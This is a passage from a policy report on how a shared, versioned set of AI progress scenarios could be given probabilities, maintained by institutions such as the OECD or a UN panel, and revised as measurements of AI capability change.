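Planners can often manage without that agreement. Suppose a government could spend £2 billion on securing its computers against attacks that would come only with rapid AI progress, and this would prevent £40 billion of damage if progress were rapid (both figures are invented). The spending is worthwhile if the probability of rapid progress is above 5 percent. Someone who thinks the probability is 14 percent, the average among the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed, would approve it, and so would someone who thinks it is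 40 percent. They would disagree if the protection cost £10 billion, because the threshold would then be 25 percent. A planner who knows the threshold can tell whether the experts' disagreement matters for the decision.

Some models also need probabilities to represent what people inside a scenario believe. GATE has an optional feature in which the decision-maker assigns probabilities to several possible relationships between computing power and automation, then rules out those that no longer fit the evidence as AI develops. Epoch AI points out that this uncertainty can reduce or delay investment. A scenario in which rapid progress surprises investors could therefore turn out differently from one in which they expect it, even if AI becomes equally capable in both.

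### Exact stories and ranges

A probability is useful only if people know exactly what it refers to. If a forecaster thought that growth in 2030 was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20 percent, the chance of a figure that rounds to 15.4 percent would be half a percent, while the chance of growth above 10 percent would be 50 percent. The other details of the extreme scenario make an exact match even less likely. Futures quite similar to the scenario may still be likely enough to deserve preparation, so the low probability of an exact match is not a good reason to dismiss it.

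A forecaster has to turn the stories into ranges that cover every possibility and don't overlap before giving them meaningful probabilities. Anthropic's three scenarios, for example, have growth rates of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent. A maintainer could draw the boundaries halfway between them, at 3.9 and 10.4 percent, and ask how likely growth is to fall in each range. The three answers must add up to 100 percent. The probabilities in the survey by Karger and colleagues add up to 100 percent, which makes sense only if each scenario also stands for similar futures.

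The range a future falls into also depends on the measure. A future with 5 percent growth and 12 percent unemployment would count as substantial if sorted by growth but extreme if sorted by unemployment. Moving a boundary between ranges would also change the probabilities, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. It seems best to define the ranges by what AI can do, since researchers will use the scenarios to study growth and unemployment. In GO-Science's set, a forecaster could sensibly estimate the chance that AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work. The chance that Take-Off happens with all six of its scores would be much smaller and of little use.

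### Linking scenarios to forecasting questions

Forecasters could also leave the scenarios as they are and estimate the probability of particular events in them. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, did this with AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. In one, people get many of the benefits of AGI from powerful but controllable tools with limited ability to act on their own. The other describes decentralised progress that emphasises defensive technologies. The institute chose them because people often mention such futures but rarely work out the details. It then worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about key milestones in each scenario.

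Forecasts can change while the scenarios stay the same. A forecasting question also needs a date and a rule for deciding the answer, which a story can leave vague. Comments on the launch showed the need for such detail. Petrini and Erkers had reported that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred the future with AI tools, at least for the near term. This surprised one reader, whose own survey on the same forum had given a ban on AI agents only one vote out of 39, though the reader conceded that the survey implied a permanent ban. In reply, the project agreed that people mostly saw the tools as an interim solution and might have reacted differently to a future that was "locked in forever". A question with an end date would have made clear whether people were judging an interim arrangement or a permanent one.

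The project also offered a $5,000 prize for the best comments rather than the most accurate forecasts. This is a sensible way to find flaws in a scenario, but it gives people less reason to work hard on the probabilities. The earlier Metaculus workshop had already drawn few answers to each question.

Readers can't calculate the probability of a whole scenario from its milestone probabilities alone. If two milestones each have a 50 percent chance, the chance of both happening could be anywhere from zero to 50 percent, depending on how they are related. A milestone may also be just as likely in a rival scenario, in which case reaching it doesn't help readers tell which scenario is coming true.

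Conditional forecasts, which say how likely an event is if a given scenario comes about, would help to pick out the informative milestones. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI has a 20 percent chance of following the fast trajectory. A certain milestone has an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2028 on that trajectory and a 20 percent chance otherwise (all figures invented). If it arrives, the probability of the fast trajectory rises to

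(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5.

If the milestone had an 80 percent chance either way, the probability would stay at 20 percent.

Quantified scenarios make such questions easier to write. Korinek and colleagues note that researchers could potentially measure every input to their model. Their equations imply that by the start of 2028 AI would be able to affect about 29 percent of tasks in the extreme scenario and 16 percent in the modest one. Most of the difference in GDP and unemployment appears later, so questions about what AI can do should distinguish the scenarios sooner than questions about jobs. But forecasters would first have to agree on how to measure the share of tasks AI can affect. The 2026 estimate of 14 percent is based on how people use Claude, gives half weight to tasks where AI only assists, and leaves out tasks for which few people use Claude. A broader measure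 could make the economy look closer to the extreme scenario without any change in AI.

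## Who would maintain the set

The maintainer would be the organisation or group that decides what enters the set and publishes new versions. It would also write down and explain definitions such as "half of all tasks", which researchers can't use properly otherwise. Several organisations already do parts of this work for their own scenarios, but none does it for a set shared across economics, security and government.

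### The work and the candidates

Users from different fields would disagree about which scenarios to include. A security analyst may need a scenario with a treaty on advanced AI, while a labour economist may care more about one in which robotics advances slowly. The maintainer would also have to settle disputes over definitions, such as whether AI that can finish a month-long software project but can't help a nurse belongs on the middle trajectory.

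The maintainer would then publish the definitions and figures as data that other people's models can read, and keep old versions available. It would also have to answer users' questions. A maintainer in regular contact with users might have noticed that the British health department had given "Access" a new meaning.

This work costs money every year, and Klee's estimate of $1.5 million covers only the first edition of a report. Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* is a better guide to running costs. It reports a team of nine and a budget of $950,000, most of it for salaries. At that rate, four people working full-time on a scenario set would cost a little over $400,000 a year. Governments and AI companies could easily afford that, so the harder problem is finding funders who will pay every year without interfering with the content.

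Pouget and Dennis proposed four criteria for the host of an international report on the risks of advanced AI, drawing on a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School held in July 2024. They said the host should be competent, free from capture by any government or company, able to keep working when its members or funders quarrel, and open to a broad range of countries.

A scenario maintainer needs much the same qualities, plus speed and steady funding. The table gives rough judgements. Legitimacy here means that people who had no part in the choices would still accept them as fair.

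| Possible maintainer | Expertise | Independence | Legitimacy | Speed | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal research network | High | High | Low | High | Insecure |
| Government foresight office | Fairly high | Medium | High at home, low abroad | High | Fairly secure |
| Coalition of interests | High on its own subject | Medium | Medium | High | Depends on grants |
| AI company's institute | High on capabilities | Low | Low | High | Ample, but the company decides |
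| OECD | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Fairly secure |
| UN scientific panel | Uncertain | Medium | High | Probably low | Uncertain |

### Networks and foresight offices

Convergence Analysis founded the AI Scenarios Network in July 2024, and it grew to more than 30 researchers. The network aimed to raise awareness of scenario research and argue for its importance, not to agree on a shared set of scenarios.

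In March 2025 Convergence Analysis still listed the network among its ongoing work. But the institute's funding was due to run out that June, and it needed another $440,000 to last until the end of the year. There seems to be no public record of the network meeting after that spring, so it has probably stopped.

Some of the people and ideas moved elsewhere. Deric Cheng, who led the institute's work on AI governance, is now director of research at the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that wants everyone to share in AI's economic benefits. He also leads the AGI Social Contract, which had been Convergence Analysis's largest project. Researchers can manage when projects move like this, but it is harder for someone who based a study on a scenario in 2024 and wants to ask about a definition two years later.

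A larger research institute can keep scenarios in use for longer. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) combines observations from 26 games that used two scenarios of severe economic disruption from advanced AI. But RAND controlled both the scenarios and the games, so it did not have to persuade independent teams to adopt them.

Government foresight offices have permanent staff. GO-Science offers to help departments apply its scenarios, a service that an informal network would struggle to sustain. It also says that the scenarios are not government policy, which should make it easier to describe futures that ministers would dislike. But a ministry in Brazil or India has little reason to adopt scenarios that a British office wrote for British departments, and no say in how they change.

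Britain has since created a second public body that works on scenarios. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, the new AI Economics Institute will gather evidence on AI's economic effects and develop models and scenarios for the whole economy. The Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson chairs it. More than 30 firms have agreed to share data on AI in the workplace, and the plans include a working group with Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers.

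The institute will hire outside economists alongside civil servants and commission research from others, so it could become a strong maintainer of scenarios for economic studies. Its scenarios would be less useful to a security analyst. Britain could also end up with two official accounts of what AI will be able to do, unless the institute takes its capability trajectories from GO-Science.

Governments can also share the work with a think tank. In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran a one-day scenario exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the findings as preliminary and invites improvements. Working with a think tank lets officials contribute without turning the result into government policy, but someone still has to handle the suggested improvements after the exercise ends.

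### Coalitions and companies

The Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust held a workshop in Washington on 29 and 30 July 2026 that tested how well groups with opposing interests can work from the same scenarios. About a third of the 46 participants came from industry, including leading AI developers. Most of the others came from unions and civil society organisations, and a few were guests from international institutions.

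All participants worked with two futures for 2030, which the organisers based partly on the OECD's trajectories. In the "Slow" future, AI improves more and more slowly, and underemployment and unstable incomes spread without much effect on the headline unemployment rate. In the "Fast" future, AI and robotics advance quickly and jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. Partnership on AI reports that small groups revised a list of possible policies and then voted on which were most promising.

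Participants disagreed about how likely each future was but could still use both to compare policies, which is encouraging for a reference set. However, they voted on policies, not on which futures to include. The Windfall Trust leads the work on the scenarios, while Partnership on AI develops the recommendations. The workshop is therefore weaker evidence that unions and AI companies could choose a common set together.

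A steering committee of 19 people advises the project. Partnership on AI lists members from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft alongside union leaders, academics, the World Bank, the United Nations Development Programme and two African research organisations. The group is unusually broad for work on AI and jobs, but it would need quite different members to write scenarios for security analysts. The project depends on a grant from the Heising-Simons Foundation, and a common set would have to outlast any single grant.

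AI companies have the money to maintain the set and much of the data it would need. Anthropic's in-house think tank, the Anthropic Institute, already has an economic model with three scenarios, and the company has pledged $350 million for research and reskilling. Anthropic can also see what its newest systems do before outsiders can test them.

The obvious problem with having Anthropic maintain the set is independence. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Anthropic proposes wage insurance and capital accounts now, and more generous unemployment insurance if unemployment reaches recession levels. It would reserve new kinds of tax and payments similar to a basic income for unprecedented unemployment. If Anthropic also maintained the scenarios, it would influence which futures governments think are worth preparing for, and so when they start to consider those taxes. Even if its researchers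 were completely fair, other people would have a reason to distrust the scenarios.

The company also decides what priority the institute's work gets. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told The Verge that apart from training its most advanced models, the company allocates computing power each week to whatever seems most important. The institute therefore has no fixed share, though Clark doesn't expect conflicts. A scenario set needs little computing power, but its users need to know that staff will still be there to maintain it when the company has other priorities. It would be better for companies to supply data, and perhaps some of the money, to a maintainer they don't control.

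### International bodies

Pouget and Dennis argue that no single organisation can lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks, because the requirements conflict. The IPCC has great political weight partly because representatives of 195 governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line, but its full assessment process takes five to seven years. A small group of scientists can work much faster, but governments that had no part in the work may ignore it.

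Pouget and Dennis recommend two reports. The United Nations would produce a broad one over several years, with governments deeply involved. Independent scientists would publish a narrower one on advanced AI at least once a year, and governments would have only limited influence, such as endorsing the questions. Pouget and Dennis assign scenarios to the independent scientists because governments could easily politicise scenarios during drafting.

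If every government could veto a scenario, the United States and China might each object to one in which the other takes the lead, and the remaining scenarios would probably be dull. But Pouget and Dennis say that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable.

They considered three hosts for the independent report:

| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust in disputes | Globally inclusive |
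|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

These were first impressions from 2024, when the safety institutes were new. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from many countries, often gets funding project by project. That would be awkward for a set that needs the same staff from year to year.

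The OECD has the clearest role in scenarios of any international body. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery chair its Expert Group on AI Futures, according to the OECD (2025) summary of a November 2024 meeting. According to the OECD (2025) summary of a March 2025 meeting, the group had agreed to explore scenarios of how AI may evolve and affect particular sectors and topics.

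The group could advise a maintainer but could hardly maintain the set itself. OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) describes plans for 90-minute meetings every six to eight weeks, or about 10 to 13 hours a year. Staff or commissioned researchers would have to do most of the work, as Hobbs and colleagues did for the OECD's existing scenarios. Meetings also follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This allows people to speak frankly, but outsiders can't see whose interests prevailed.

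The OECD's larger weakness is its membership. It has 38 mostly wealthy members, and Pouget and Dennis doubt that China could join the work as an equal partner. OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) records a concern about making the OECD a "standard maker" and developing countries "standard takers". That concern applies directly to a reference set, which is a kind of standard.

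The International AI Safety Report has used the OECD's trajectories but maintains no scenarios of its own. A common set would give its writers more to draw on, and they could point out where the scenarios no longer fit the evidence. Maintaining the set as well would give them a second job, when the report already takes more than a hundred people many months.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and harder to judge. Under the drafts that Pouget and Dennis saw in 2024, the panel would assess AI's risks every year, and it could use scenarios to do so but wouldn't have to write them. Bommasani (2025) wrote in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the panel's exact function was still unclear in autumn 2025, and that remarks by President Trump at the UN might have put its role in jeopardy. If governments come to trust the panel, its endorsement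 could make a common set acceptable in countries that would not accept one from the OECD.

### One body or several

Bommasani thinks AI policy has plenty of organisations that produce evidence and a few that bring it together, but none that helps scientists reach a consensus. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take this on. More than 16,000 people from many countries and fields attended in person in 2024. Policymakers are also likely to respect a conclusion that AI researchers accept.

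Bommasani concedes that NeurIPS has close ties to industry. Companies send many of the participants, have people in the conference's leadership and provide much of its funding. Bommasani believes the conference can manage these ties, much as it manages conflicts of interest when researchers review papers. But a reviewer with a conflict can hand a paper to someone else. If the question is how fast AI will advance, a large part of the field has a stake in the answer, and excluding everyone with a stake would remove much of the expertise.

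NeurIPS would be a good place to check whether a capability trajectory is technically plausible. Its participants know less about how hospitals adopt technology or how governments negotiate, so they shouldn't choose the whole set.

Pouget and Dennis want several bodies to work in parallel because each has different strengths, but Bommasani warns that parallel attempts at consensus can fragment that consensus. For a reference set, whether parallel work helps depends on the task. If two bodies publish rival sets, researchers still can't easily compare their results. But several bodies can review one set, supply data for it or translate it for users, and this should improve it.

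A small independent board could choose the scenarios, while an established organisation such as the OECD employed the staff, published the data and answered questions. The board would need the final say over the content, or the organisation's member governments could reopen every choice. AI researchers could check how the scenarios describe the development of AI capabilities, and experts in each field could add details for that field.

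### An open platform for climate models

Climate researchers have tried to open up similar work. In a model intercomparison project, several teams run their models on the same assumptions and compare the results. *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios* (Fujimori, Krey and colleagues, 2025) reports that such projects produced 937 of the 1,336 scenarios in the IPCC's sixth assessment. The European Union funded many of the recent projects, and teams generally had to belong to a project's consortium to take part. European models came to dominate the results.

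Fujimori and colleagues propose a platform open to anyone with an integrated assessment model. A group with an idea for a model comparison would send a short proposal to a central organisation, perhaps the existing Integrated Assessment Modelling Consortium, which would decide whether the comparison was worth many teams' time. A steering committee would then write a protocol with common instructions for all the models and publish it for comment before anyone ran it. Outsiders could criticise the design, and a team whose model didn't fit the protocol could ask for a change.

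Teams would register their models and submit results to a shared database. Quality checks would build on those some projects already use. Results must agree with historical statistics and be feasible in the near term. For example, a model can't add many nuclear power stations within a few years if none are planned. The figures must also be consistent with each other, so that the parts add up to the total. The organisers of each comparison would correct errors and write up the findings, and the data would become public once the paper appeared.

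Similar checks would be useful for AI scenarios. The historical check would reject the OECD's Progress Stalls, because software agents can already do more than it describes. A near-term check could reject a scenario that needs more computing power next year than the data centres under construction could supply. But these checks can only remove bad scenarios, so if 50 pass and the set has room for five, somebody still has to choose among them.

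Fujimori and colleagues write that an open process would take more people and more time, and could make research less efficient. Quality control alone could take a lot of work, although software could do some of it. Several governments support the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates comparisons of physical climate models, but the consortium for integrated assessment models has no such support. Fujimori and colleagues want several countries to fund the work so that no one country biases it, but no funding mechanism exists yet. They warn that without extra resources, the community may have to give up other priorities.

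They recommend a gradual change. The consortium has already published a protocol for national scenarios and invited teams to submit results. This was the first open call of its kind in the field. Researchers have compared these models for decades and still can't fund a fully open system, so an AI set should probably start small too. A maintainer could publish one draft for comment long before trying to run a platform for everybody's scenarios.

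### What "community-maintained" would require

More than 300 members of two library organisations, the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) and the Coalition for Networked Information (CNI), helped to shape a set of AI scenarios for research libraries. According to ARL and CNI (2024), members contributed through focus groups, workshops and interviews over one winter and spring, while staff and a consultant ran the process. This consultation was broad and fast, but a community maintains a set only if its members can also change it after publication.

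If anyone could submit scenarios, the maintainer would need a filter. NeurIPS received more than 25,000 papers in 2025, and an AI system can now write a plausible scenario in minutes. The maintainer could require each submission to name a study that needs the new scenario and explain why no existing combination of layers will do. This would screen out vivid stories that no study needs, but a team that wants to combine slow progress in robotics with fast progress in office work could easily meet the requirement.

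AI could help with the sorting. The German appliedAI Institute publishes an outlook on AI progress over the next 36 months. Its *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) describes a system in which AI-based methods look for relevant developments and human experts review the summaries. The institute warns that the system may miss or misinterpret some developments, so a maintainer should let people decide which submissions to reject. A longer study by the institute has a chapter on upkeep that covers an expert panel, versions, quality assurance and outside contributions, so at least one small organisation has planned for this work.

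A scenario board should tell people why it rejected their suggestions. Bommasani describes how IPCC authors try to reach agreement through repeated discussion instead of a vote, and record disagreement when they can't. A scenario board could likewise publish a short reason for each decision and let members add a dissent. It might write, for example, that it rejected a scenario with a global ban on advanced AI because users can already add the ban as a policy assumption. Someone who disagreed could then challenge that reason. The board could keep its discussions private, as the OECD does, as long as it published its decisions and reasons.

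Few people know the subject well, so a maintainer that excluded everyone with a possible conflict of interest would be short of experts. Anton Korinek, for instance, helped to write Anthropic's economic scenarios and sits on Partnership on AI's steering committee. The maintainer should instead publish such ties and limit what people who have them can decide.

AI company staff could comment on a capability trajectory and provide evidence, but not vote on it. Their interest could bias the result in either direction, since a fast trajectory may attract both investors and regulators. The same rule should cover officials whose governments are competing over AI. No single funder should pay so much that the set could not continue without that funder.

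Wider participation would change the set's content as well as its reputation. At the July workshop, participants discussing the United States generally put training first in both futures, while those in the global discussions more often thought it mattered most in the slow future. The global groups were also wary of borrowing to pay for new policies, because some countries already have heavy debts. A committee of Americans and Europeans might overlook public debt when describing the social setting, although it limits what many governments can do when jobs disappear.

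Countries that feel excluded can also make their own scenarios. The AI Alliance Network, founded in Moscow in December 2024, has run an international foresight study called AI Horizons. In the Arab News article *AI Alliance Network expands to shape a shared AI future*, a supporter of the project complains that Western academics have dominated the agenda and left many nations behind. The complaint is fair for most existing AI scenario sets, though a network that began in Moscow has its own problems with independence.

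An open invitation won't be enough to fix this. Fujimori and colleagues point out that China and Brazil already have experienced climate modelling teams that mainly need a way to take part and steady funding, while some countries have no team and need years of training and support. A maintainer could begin by paying researchers in a few such countries to use the common scenarios to study their own questions, and could give some of them seats on the board.

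## How often the set would be revised

Climate researchers began work on their current scenario framework around 2010, and the IPCC finished the assessment that used it in 2023. A set of AI scenarios that took 13 years would be of little use. However, some of the delay came from running climate models, which AI scenarios would not require.

### The climate timetable

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| About 2010 | Researchers start to design the framework |
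| 2017 | The overview of the SSPs appears in print, after going online in 2016 |
| 2021 to 2023 | The IPCC publishes the assessment that uses them |
| June 2023 | Designers of the next emissions scenarios meet in Reading, England |
| Late 2023 and May 2024 | Reviewers comment on two drafts |
| September 2024 | Modelling teams start to calculate emissions and land use |
| April 2026 | The designers publish the final design |
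| Spring 2026 | Planned start of the first climate-model runs |

Climate models caused a long delay in the previous round. According to van Vuuren and colleagues, getting from the emissions data to the final climate-model runs took from 2015 to 2020, so the first five years of the projections had already passed when the results arrived. Researchers who study floods or harvests waited even longer, because they had to add local detail to the results and correct their biases first. The IPCC's volume on impacts could therefore make only limited use of the new runs. A set of AI scenarios would not need climate-model runs, so an economist could use a capability trajectory on the day it appears.

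In the new round, 34 months passed between the meeting in Reading and the published design. The first 15 months went on webinars, drafts and comments, including one review by about 80 volunteers and another open to scientists and other users. The modelling teams then spent about a year and a half calculating emissions. None of the 34 months was spent waiting for climate models, and the designers expect the first climate runs to take only about three months.

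A maintainer of AI scenarios who consulted as widely and asked several economic modelling teams for figures could easily take as long. At that pace, if design of a set for 2030 began in December 2026, the set would appear in October 2029. Climate researchers can tolerate the wait because their scenarios run to 2100, so five lost years are only about 6 percent of the period.

They revise their descriptions of society even more slowly. *Community Scenarios beyond the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (van Ruijven, Ebi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the committee that coordinates the SSPs has started a review of the whole framework. It will hold workshops until mid-2027, and an expert meeting that year will propose what to do next. The five narratives will therefore be at least ten years old before anyone replaces them.

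### Two editions from GO-Science

GO-Science did not have to wait for climate models, but its first set of scenarios was still out of date in some respects when it was published. It wrote the scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025, by which time roughly a quarter of the period they covered had passed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a system that cost far less to train than its Western competitors, and American policy had begun to turn from safety towards growth. GO-Science mentions both developments when it explains why it needed new scenarios.

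The second edition followed 14 months later, in June 2026, and cites measurements from as late as February. GO-Science can evidently publish much faster than it did the first time.

| Part of the set | What GO-Science did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Method, 2030 end date, number of scenarios | Kept them |
| Critical uncertainties | Kept them broadly, but made labour displacement a separate one |
| Limits on computing power, data and algorithms | Moved them from the uncertainty about ownership to the one about capability |
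| Names | Changed "Safety" to "Security", for example, and "Geopolitics" to "Global cooperation" |
| Evidence behind the uncertainties | Rewrote all of it |
| Scenario narratives | Wrote five new ones |

The list of uncertainties stayed almost the same through three years of rapid change, but the evidence about AI changed much more. This is a good reason to keep the two separate in a common set, so that a maintainer can replace the evidence without redesigning the whole set. GO-Science also tried to make the new edition last by describing what AI can do in 2030 instead of following individual models.

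The small changes may cause users more trouble than the large ones. Users can easily tell a new narrative from an old one, but a department that assessed its plans under "Safety" can't tell from the name whether "Security" covers the same things. GO-Science explains the new names in its chapter on methods. A common set with users in many countries would need a list explaining any new names with every edition.

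### How quickly the capability figures date

METR's measure of task length shows why the evidence needed rewriting. GO-Science reports that the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months.

METR itself finds a similar pace for the same period but a slower one over longer periods. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

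The 12-hour figure is uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time varies much less, from 3.6 months if the true figure were 5.3 hours to 2.3 months if it were 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports the same pattern after reanalysing METR's data. A systematic error in the human completion times could make the task lengths 2.3 times too high or too low, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis.

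The doublings also may not all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Almost three of the seven and a half doublings fall in that easier range. The 180-fold increase therefore exaggerates the early progress, but this can't explain the later rise from half an hour to 12 hours.

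METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the paper's full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times behind these figures are estimates.

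At that pace, task length grows tenfold in a year, which is too fast for some existing scenarios to stay current. AI passed the four-hour level in the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario within months, and by November 2026 it had probably also passed the two-day level in Progress Slows, if those are working days. The evidence behind both levels ended in October 2025, so two of the four levels were probably out of date little more than a year later.

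AI may be improving more slowly at ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October.

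METR's new tasks show a similar gap. Some require judgement. When AI systems had to design evaluations for METR's own research, METR's staff considered none of the results good enough to use. A maintainer who revised the whole capability trajectory whenever software scores rose would therefore exaggerate progress elsewhere. It would be better to revise only the software figure until there is evidence about the others.

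### Forecasters on a faster clock

Sarma and colleagues warn that if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, annual assessments "will be too slow ...". They want several indicators tracked in real time, an approach closer to quantitative finance than to traditional technology forecasting. Their argument is about monitoring AI, and only part of it applies to scenarios. An official can look up the latest measurement without a new set of scenarios, but the set needs to change when a measurement rules out one of its futures or falls outside all of them.

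Forecasters already revise their predictions more often than this. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest task length on METR's measure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after a 12-hour result on the same measure, Cotra called the software forecasts "much too conservative".

The AI Futures Project appears to update its forecasts about every quarter, and in November it published an extra update, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the forecasters involved now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. Before this update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

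A large change in a forecast might not require any change to a scenario set that already has an accelerated trajectory. The set's maintainer could link to the latest forecasts, which could change every month without a revision to the set. But if new forecasts predict faster progress than the accelerated trajectory, the set doesn't cover them.

### What each revision costs

Every new version makes it harder to compare studies. Suppose two teams start work at random times within the same two years, and each uses the newest version. The table shows the chance that they use the same version. It also shows how much task length grows between versions if it doubles every 3.6 months.

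| Time between versions | Growth in task length | Chance that both teams use the same version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | About 100-fold | 100% |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 50% |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 25% |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 12.5% |
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 4% |

Monthly versions would keep the figures current but almost defeat the purpose of a common set. They would also be impractical for slow research. Karger and colleagues took about four months to collect their survey responses, so monthly updates would have forced them to ignore several versions or ask respondents about different scenarios.

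Comparing results from different versions can mislead, as METR's measure shows. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's o3 model rose from 94 to 121 minutes, and its estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214. GPT-5's estimate is therefore about 1.5 times o3's on the old tasks and 1.8 times on the new ones, but comparing GPT-5's new estimate with o3's old one would give a ratio of 2.3. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, so readers can't avoid this problem for the other 19 by using only the new version.

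### Schedules, triggers and a stable core

A fixed schedule lets research teams and funders plan. If a ministry knows a new version comes out every January, it can start a large study in February and be fairly sure the scenarios will still be current when it finishes. But AI developers don't follow the same calendar, so an important result in March would have to wait ten months to be reflected in the scenarios.

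Revisions triggered by events would avoid that wait. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments that assume AI will advance slowly should revise that assumption when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. If the best systems can now complete a week-long project and that length doubles every 3.6 months, they would reach two weeks around March 2027. Each trigger works only once, so the maintainer would have to keep setting new ones.

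The research trigger is harder to apply, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding is that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. But a doubled pace doesn't show whether AI has automated half of the research. Outsiders can't easily check the pace or the automated share, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

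Mowshowitz writes that the assessment led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. The AI Futures Project published its extra update five days later, based mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. A scenario maintainer under the same pressure might rush out a revision based on evidence it couldn't see. It would be safer for a trigger to start a short review. The maintainer would publish its decision within perhaps a month, and could decide to change nothing.

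The remaining option is to keep a stable core and update the numbers more often. The SSPs already work this way, since their narratives have stayed the same while the population and GDP figures have changed. In an AI set, the core would include the definitions, the list of layers and the descriptions of society. The maintainer could leave the core unchanged while updating measurements of what AI can do, its price and how widely people use it.

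The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is a useful precedent for a regularly updated resource. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a database of risks that other researchers had identified, intended as a common frame of reference. It began with 43 documents. By March 2025 the team had added another 22, and the database contained 1,612 risks. When a risk didn't fit the existing categories, the team changed them or created new ones. Anyone can copy and adapt the database, so a researcher can keep a private copy from a given day, but other people need a public copy of that version to check the researcher's work.

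A database of risks is easier to keep up to date than a set of scenarios. The database can grow indefinitely, and a new entry about fraud doesn't make an old one about privacy wrong. A scenario set has to stay small, so adding a scenario usually means removing another. Its figures are also tied to dates, so events can make them outdated.

The best compromise is probably to review the core every year, update the figures every six months and hold a short extra review after a trigger. The yearly review could often leave the core unchanged, so two teams using different figures would usually still share definitions, and one could rerun its model with the other's figures.

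### Version numbers and a change log

Suppose a maintainer publishes a set of scenarios for slow, continued and accelerated progress in AI capabilities. Its version numbers have up to three parts. The first part changes when the maintainer adds, removes or redefines a scenario, the second when it updates figures, and the third when it corrects a mistake. The dates and figures in this change log are invented.

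| Version | Date | Change | Advice to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | January 2027 | First edition. AI can do one-week software tasks now, and four-week tasks in 2030 on the slow trajectory | Cite the full version number |
| 1.0.1 | February 2027 | Corrects a cost that staff entered in pounds instead of dollars | Rerun any study that used this cost |
| 1.1 | July 2027 | Raises the starting level to three weeks and the 2030 figures for the two faster trajectories. The slow one stays the same | Use 1.1 for new studies. Studies already under way can keep 1.0.1 |
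| 2.0 | January 2028 | AI can now do six-week tasks, so the slow trajectory is retired. A new one has task length double once a year from this level | Run both slow trajectories when comparing with an older study |

The old slow trajectory failed because it was defined by a fixed level, which AI passed two years early. The replacement is defined by a rate of growth, from six weeks in January 2028 to 24 weeks in January 2030. If AI is better than expected next year, the maintainer can raise the starting level without writing a new scenario. The dates still matter, because slow progress from 2028 and slow progress from 2029 lead to different levels in 2030.

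In another invented example, a labour economist uses version 1.0.1 and finds that employment would fall by 2 percent on the slow trajectory. A second economist uses version 2.0 and gets 6 percent. The first economist then reruns the model with version 2.0 and gets 5 percent, so most of their apparent disagreement came from using different versions of the scenarios.

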